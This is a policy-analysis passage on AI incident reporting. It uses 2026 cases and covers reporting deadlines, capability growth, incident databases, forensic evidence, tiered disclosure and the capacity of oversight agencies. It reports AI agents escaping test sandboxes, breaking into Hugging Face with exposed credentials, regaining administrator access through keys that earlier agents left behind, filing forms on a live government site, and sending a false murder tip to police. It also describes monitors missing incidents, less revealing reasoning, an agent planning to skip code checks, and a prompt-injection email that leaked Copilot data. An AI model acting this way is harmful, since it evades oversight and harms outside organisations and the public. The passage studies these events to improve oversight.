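Representative Moran's bill would have made the biggest difference in the Hugging Face case, because its seven-day deadline applies even to harmless attempts to evade oversight. The May observations could have led to a report by about 2 June, and the 27 June alert could have led to one by 4 July. A report prompted only by the 5 July discovery could have arrived as late as 12 July, after the break-in had begun.

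OpenAI might have argued that what one team saw in May did not count as the company's knowledge. The Commerce Department might also have missed the danger, since OpenAI's own responders investigated in June and advised that the test did not need to stop. The duty to report might have been most useful inside OpenAI, because if somebody senior had needed to approve a report to the government, the leaders of incident response might have learned about the message board weeks earlier.

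GovAI's proposals would have helped more after the breach. An investigator with a legal right to records could have examined the May training, which OpenAI left out of METR's work. More reliable ways of tracing agents might also have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations sooner. Hugging Face had evidence pointing to an OpenAI server, but although the companies were in contact on 17 July, they did not make the connection until 20 July.

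The less serious incidents are harder to classify. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look like a control incident under the October federal definition, because the model moved from a practice task to a live government website without being instructed to. The false tip is less clear because Anthropic's test involved visiting real websites, and the company says the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. A regulator would probably still want to hear about it, since the police received a false statement about a murder.

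None of these rules would have led to a prompt report of the tip or the January break-in unless Anthropic had also monitored its tests more closely.

### Could an earlier report have prevented a later incident?

Anthropic's January break-in is the best example. It happened in a test built by the same outside company as the three later break-ins, and all four tests had internet access that should have been off. If someone had noticed the mistake in January and checked every test for it, the later break-ins would probably not have happened, but correcting only the January test might have left the others exposed. Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four break-ins.

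OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search two days later, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the following day had found its three break-ins. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company's report helping another to find a danger. The help came through a public post and did not depend on a confidential sharing scheme or a legal duty.

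But Anthropic applied the lesson too narrowly at first. It began by searching hacking tests, in which internet access was supposed to be off, and only later examined ordinary tests in which access was deliberately on. If 19 of the visa forms do date from August 2026, Claude submitted them after that first search. Anthropic switched off live internet access for every internal test in October. Doing so in July would presumably have prevented those 19 submissions. The false tip went out on 18 July, three days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the disclosure could not have prevented it.

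An earlier warning to Hugging Face might also have helped. In May, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face access tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, but the agents used exposed credentials again in July. A warning in May could have prompted Hugging Face to search for and cancel exposed credentials. This might only have slowed the agents down, because they also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

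One incident can also make later ones easier. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the company's software server, and used them to regain administrator access. Finding the July activity a week sooner would have given OpenAI a chance to remove the keys and code before the later agents used them.

### What changed, and whether the companies deserve more credit

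OpenAI stopped using ExploitGym, shut down the research model behind most of the attack and rebuilt the compromised systems. It also promised to centralize its incident response and monitor its models' written reasoning. Anthropic added monitors that can block actions as they happen, security requirements for outside testing companies, and new tests based on the break-ins. In a simulation of the hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far this result applies outside a simulation.

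Some of the new monitors can miss incidents, which then go unreported. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because, like the model itself, they treated it as part of a simulation. Its live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. Fortune reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, substantially less revealing about possible misbehaviour. If that trend continues, companies that rely on reading their models' reasoning will detect and report fewer incidents, even if the number of incidents does not fall.

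Both companies can fairly say that they disclosed more than the law required. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records and told organisations about break-ins they might never have discovered. OpenAI published a detailed account of its own mistakes and gave outsiders more than a thousand agent records. Officials criticised them and regulators took an interest, while a rival that had never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose. Punishing the companies that search most thoroughly would probably lead to fewer reports.

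This defence is stronger for Anthropic's searches than for OpenAI's record as a whole. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident only after outsiders had published it, and Australia waited 84 days for notice about Medicare. Even when a company was open about an incident, it decided which records outsiders could see. A safe harbour for prompt reports would protect the companies that look for incidents, but the law would still need to require the others to search.

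In September OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" for standards on when and how to share such incidents and promised a framework within weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Anthropic is setting up regular reports with its own criteria. If each developer writes its own criteria, one may count a false police tip and another may not, and nobody will be able to compare their totals. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four break-ins on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. It will have at least eight weeks and access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees will be free to share confidential information.

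## How far the methods carry over to advanced AI

METR's investigation of Anthropic's break-ins will take at least eight weeks. That would be fast for aviation, where the NTSB took about a year to finish investigating the Potomac collision. But aircraft change very little in a year, while an AI developer may release a more capable model before an eight-week investigation ends.

### How much models change during a delay

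OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. One rough way to measure how much AI changes in that time is the length of task that the best models can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, or about 122 days, then in 84 days it grows by a factor of

2^(84/122) ≈ 1.6.

If the best models could do five-hour tasks at the time of the incident, they could do eight-hour tasks by the time the warning arrived.

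Researchers disagree about the doubling time. METR, which developed the measure, put it at 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were close to four months. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued.

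| Delay before the warning | Growth if doubling takes 89 days | 122 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 84 days | 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| One year | 17 times | 8 times | 3.6 times |

The disagreement hardly matters for a delay of 15 days, but it matters a great deal for a delay of a year.

The calculation assumes smooth growth, although capabilities jump when new models are released. It also counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. A model that can do longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. In Anthropic's simulation of its own break-ins, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5 did.

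Warnings about the equipment around a model stay useful even though models change quickly. If a testing company leaves an internet connection on by mistake, other developers can check their own connections whichever model they are running. Warnings about a model's behaviour need to name the exact version, and recipients should repeat the test on their newest models. Ordinary rule-making is too slow to keep a detailed list of dangerous behaviours up to date. CISA's cyber reporting rule will have taken nearly five years. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double about 14 times in that period. Legislators could put the duty to report in the law and let an agency revise the list every few months.

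### Counting incidents without knowing how much people use AI

Here is an invented example of how reports can mislead people about risk.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 20 | 60 |
| Share of incidents reported | 10% | 15% |
| True number of incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Tasks given to AI agents | 1 million | 4 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 200 | 100 |

The number of incidents doubled while the rate per task halved, but someone who saw only the reports would think that the danger had tripled. A company needs the rate to decide whether to use an agent, and an office needs the total number of incidents to decide how many investigators to hire.

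Officials would not normally know what share of incidents companies had reported. Sixty reports in the second year could mean 600 incidents if the share had stayed at 10%, or only 200 if it had risen to 30%. Even if companies reported every incident, officials could not calculate a rate without knowing the number of tasks.

The choice of unit also affects incident rates. Car safety researchers can count miles driven, but an AI agent's task may last ten minutes or ten hours. If tasks get longer, incidents per task may rise even when incidents per hour do not. Developers would therefore need to report the number of tasks, how long their agents ran, and how much of that time the agents had internet access.

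The two best-known public collections of AI incidents do not have this information. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and that human editors approve it and link it to an incident. The reports come from news stories, academic papers and official investigations. By October 2025 the database had about 5,300 reports on about 1,200 incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds cases for its own monitor in the news media. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the two define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD requires actual harm and classes an event that could plausibly lead to harm as a hazard.

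These collections can show that a type of failure has happened and whom it affected, and they sometimes include cases that the developer would not have reported. But they miss incidents that never became public and seldom contain enough detail to establish a cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. In one the vehicle misjudged unexpected braking, and in the other it misread a stop sign. A database could put both accidents in the same category, although the two failures need different fixes.

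Public health officials also have to work with late and incomplete reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose that experts borrow their approach and judge which of six phases a type of AI incident is in:

- no known cases;
- rare;
- expanding rapidly without effective controls;
- common and uncontrolled;
- common but controlled;
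- rare and controlled.

Statistical models would help by correcting for reporting delays, growing use and bursts of media attention.

Self-driving cars offered a good check on the AI Incident Database, because companies testing them in California must report collisions within ten days and disclose how many miles the cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared the database with these official collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The researchers also sorted each month into a phase using each source separately, and the phases matched only 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance. Allowing for late news coverage didn't improve the agreement much.

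The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. But it shows how mileage figures can change a reader's impression of the same incidents.

Abraham and colleagues then read the news reports themselves and identified when Waymo and Cruise, two self-driving car companies, had expanded or stopped testing. They conclude that people who know an industry can make sound judgements from incomplete data. That is plausible, but they had already seen the official figures, so it was not a blind test. They also acknowledge that they had identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was.

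A single surprising case can still be a valuable warning for AI, as a few unusual illnesses are for a drug regulator. But people can learn very little from comparing raw incident totals between companies or years unless developers also have to supply exposure data.

### Finding the cause when behaviour varies

Engineers could reproduce the 737 MAX fault, in which a false sensor reading caused the flight software to push the nose down. An AI agent, however, may do different things when given the same task twice. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment in 1% of runs. An investigator who repeats the test 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it happen, and needs about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. The developer has the same problem when checking whether a repair has worked.

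The repeated runs may also differ from the original. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, note that behaviour can depend on the model's version and settings, the documents and tools available to it, and updates by its provider. The provider may also have withdrawn the model before the investigation starts. They recommend "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links a behaviour to the exact model and conditions that produced it.

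They illustrate the problem with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant, supplied by another company, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The supplier can examine the training data and link the behaviour to poisoned examples. The firm has only its logs and prompts, which can make some other explanations less likely. The regulator can show that the assistant behaves badly but not why, and later learns that the supplier has already changed the model. The people who first notice an incident often have the least access to the evidence that would explain it.

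Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which can help investigators. In one OpenAI test, an agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. But as Ezell and colleagues explain, this reasoning does not always match what produced the agent's actions, and training a model not to mention cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Investigators should treat an agent's account as evidence to be checked against records that the agent could not alter.

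Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping several kinds of evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to provide a similar list for attacks on agents, with more emphasis on who gave an agent its task.

| Evidence | What it can help establish | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of prompts, reasoning, commands and results | What the agent read and did, and in what order | The company deletes the logs or the agent falsifies them |
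| The exact model, its settings and a history of changes | Whether the behaviour recurs and whether an update introduced it | The provider replaces the model |
| Records of tools and permissions | What the agent could reach and how it gained access | An outside tool changes after the incident |
| The agent's identity and the source of its task | Who was responsible | The task passes through several agents |

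Companies may delete this evidence too early. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept prompts and responses for 30 days by default, or up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. The EU's rules for high-risk systems require logs to be kept for at least six months. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, so a customer with a similarly hidden incident could lose the evidence under either the 30-day default or the six-month minimum. Keeping everything for years would be expensive and put users' privacy at risk. A reasonable compromise would be to keep logs longer for agents that can spend money, use passwords or reach the open internet.

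In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email containing hidden commands could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the commands for the user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those two failures would need different repairs. In other cases there may be no faulty part to find, because every model in a system works as its designers intended and the problem comes from how the models interact.

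In November 2026 House Republicans proposed an investigations board for major cyber incidents, including some involving AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would have no regulatory powers and its findings could not make anyone liable. The board would resemble aviation's separate investigators, but it would be part of CISA, so it might have to judge how CISA had handled a warning. It might also have no role in an incident without a cyberattack, such as Claude's false tip to the police.

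The aviation practice of looking for several causes suits AI well, but AI investigators would have to preserve evidence much faster and give probabilities where an aircraft engineer might give a definite answer. Some developers would wait indefinitely if they fixed nothing until a cause was proven.

### Secrets, competitors and attackers

An agent's logs may contain customers' private data and reveal how a company builds its products. Companies that fear losing trade secrets may report less. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this problem to the difficulty of verifying compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. They distinguish the evidence a company should record from the part it should disclose. A company could keep complete logs for investigators and send everyone else a much shorter account.

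Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to sharing warnings than companies sometimes fear. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. A report that a model has escaped its test environment similarly contains no information about prices or sales. The legal risk grows when companies agree on how to respond. If five developers respond by agreeing to delay their new models for three months, customers could complain that the companies had conspired to limit supply. A developer can decide on a delay by itself, and companies that want to act together can ask the Justice Department for its view in advance, but only Congress could provide a firm exemption.

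Reports can also help attackers. NASA can publish pilots' reports because a description of a confusing taxiway is of little use to a terrorist, but a description of how an AI agent got through a company's defences might be very useful to a hacker. An attacker could even target a company because it has to report incidents, hoping that its report would reveal something confidential.

Publishing only totals reduces this danger but does not remove it. If an office announces that it received seven reports of stolen passwords, a developer that filed six of them can tell that one of its few rivals had such an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend broad categories with several reports in each, but a category broad enough to hide the company may be too broad for others to learn much from. NASA can protect a pilot's name more easily because the pilot is one of many thousands.

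Tiered disclosure, which gives different recipients different amounts of detail, is the best reply to most of these problems. Kolt and colleagues proposed it for dangerous capabilities, and Pustozerova and colleagues suggest something similar for incidents. For an agent that broke into a bank, the tiers might be:

| Recipient | Information |
|---|---|
| The bank | When the agent entered, which systems it reached and what traces to look for |
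| Other developers | How the agent got out and how to test for the same weakness, without the company's name |
| Official investigators | Complete logs and supervised access to the exact model |
| The public | What happened, what harm it did and whether the developer has fixed the cause |

The public could receive more information once the repair was in place. Someone outside the company should be able to review what it withheld, since the company could otherwise call any embarrassing detail a security risk.

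### Whether agencies can use what they receive

NASA recruits experienced pilots and controllers to read its reports. An AI reporting office would need people who understand how companies train and test models, and those people can earn far more in industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged this difficulty to Congress in July, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as each of the two previous years.

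Suppose $10 million pays for 25 specialists and their equipment, and a full investigation takes five of them three months. The centre could then complete 20 investigations a year if its staff did nothing else. That might be enough for the worst incidents, but the staff also have to test new models, and thousands of near-miss reports would overwhelm them unless software did most of the sorting.

CAISSI also had no permanent director in November 2026. The administration had appointed one in April and removed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The head of CAISSI's parent institute was filling in.

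Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. At the end of that month, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the centre resume publication, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials may still share findings privately, but other developers and foreign governments cannot rely on receiving warnings that way.

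CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says The Information reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report there informally. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Companies might also be less candid with the centre if they expected political appointees to read their reports.

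The UK's AI Security Institute has far more resources than its American counterpart, CAISSI. Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, while Transformer gives the institute almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two funding estimates are closer than they look, because Transformer includes a temporary loan in CAISSI's budget. Transformer also reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI. This may mean the British institute finds more, but companies choose what to publish, and some American findings may be secret. Neither body can regulate developers, so better funding and close links with the rest of government probably explain much of the British institute's influence.

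A bill from Jay Obernolte would give the American centre $20 million a year, although he told Kratsios that it needed closer to $100 million. Federal agencies and developers do not have to follow the centre's advice, so more money alone would not make them act on it.

CISA, which would receive many of the reports about cyberattacks, has lost senior staff and may lose more. The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA cuts* reports that several important leaders have left, including the main person behind a programme that notified organisations about ransomware. The administration's 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more posts. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Senate appropriators have since sought extra money and protection for CISA's staff.

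Legislators can copy aviation's reporting forms and deadlines faster than agencies can build up staff with experience reading incident reports. That is another reason to ask for full accounts of only the most serious events, at least until agencies have more staff.

### Where AI has an advantage

A few companies develop most of the leading AI models, so a warning can reach their safety teams in an afternoon, which should make reporting easier. In this respect AI is more like nuclear power than health care. But AI developers compete much more fiercely than nuclear operators, and some of the most important are in China, so peer inspections like the nuclear industry's would be harder to arrange.

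Digital records are another advantage. Anthropic could search its old records for incidents it had missed months earlier, whereas a hospital can't replay an operation that nobody recorded. If a report describes a new kind of problem, every developer with good logs can check whether it has already had the same failure.

A developer can also change a model on its own servers for all its customers at once, whereas aircraft have to be repaired one by one, but a faulty change reaches all those customers too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering, and concluded that changes which had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. A hurried fix after an incident could cause a similar problem, so developers should test it before release and keep the old version ready to restore.

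*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while people are using them. Major providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. The controls are also less effective when people can download a model and run it on their own computers, and further training can remove safeguards built into the model.

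Abraham and colleagues found a similar contrast between self-driving cars and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Nobody could recall deepfake software, because people had already copied it thousands of times. The researchers' adjusted measure of deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. This measure is only a rough guide, because it relies on news reports and the popularity of software projects. Still, it fell after TikTok introduced a new policy in 2020, which suggests that platforms can help even when nobody can withdraw the software. Warnings about a model that anyone can download should therefore go to platforms and likely victims as well as to its developer.
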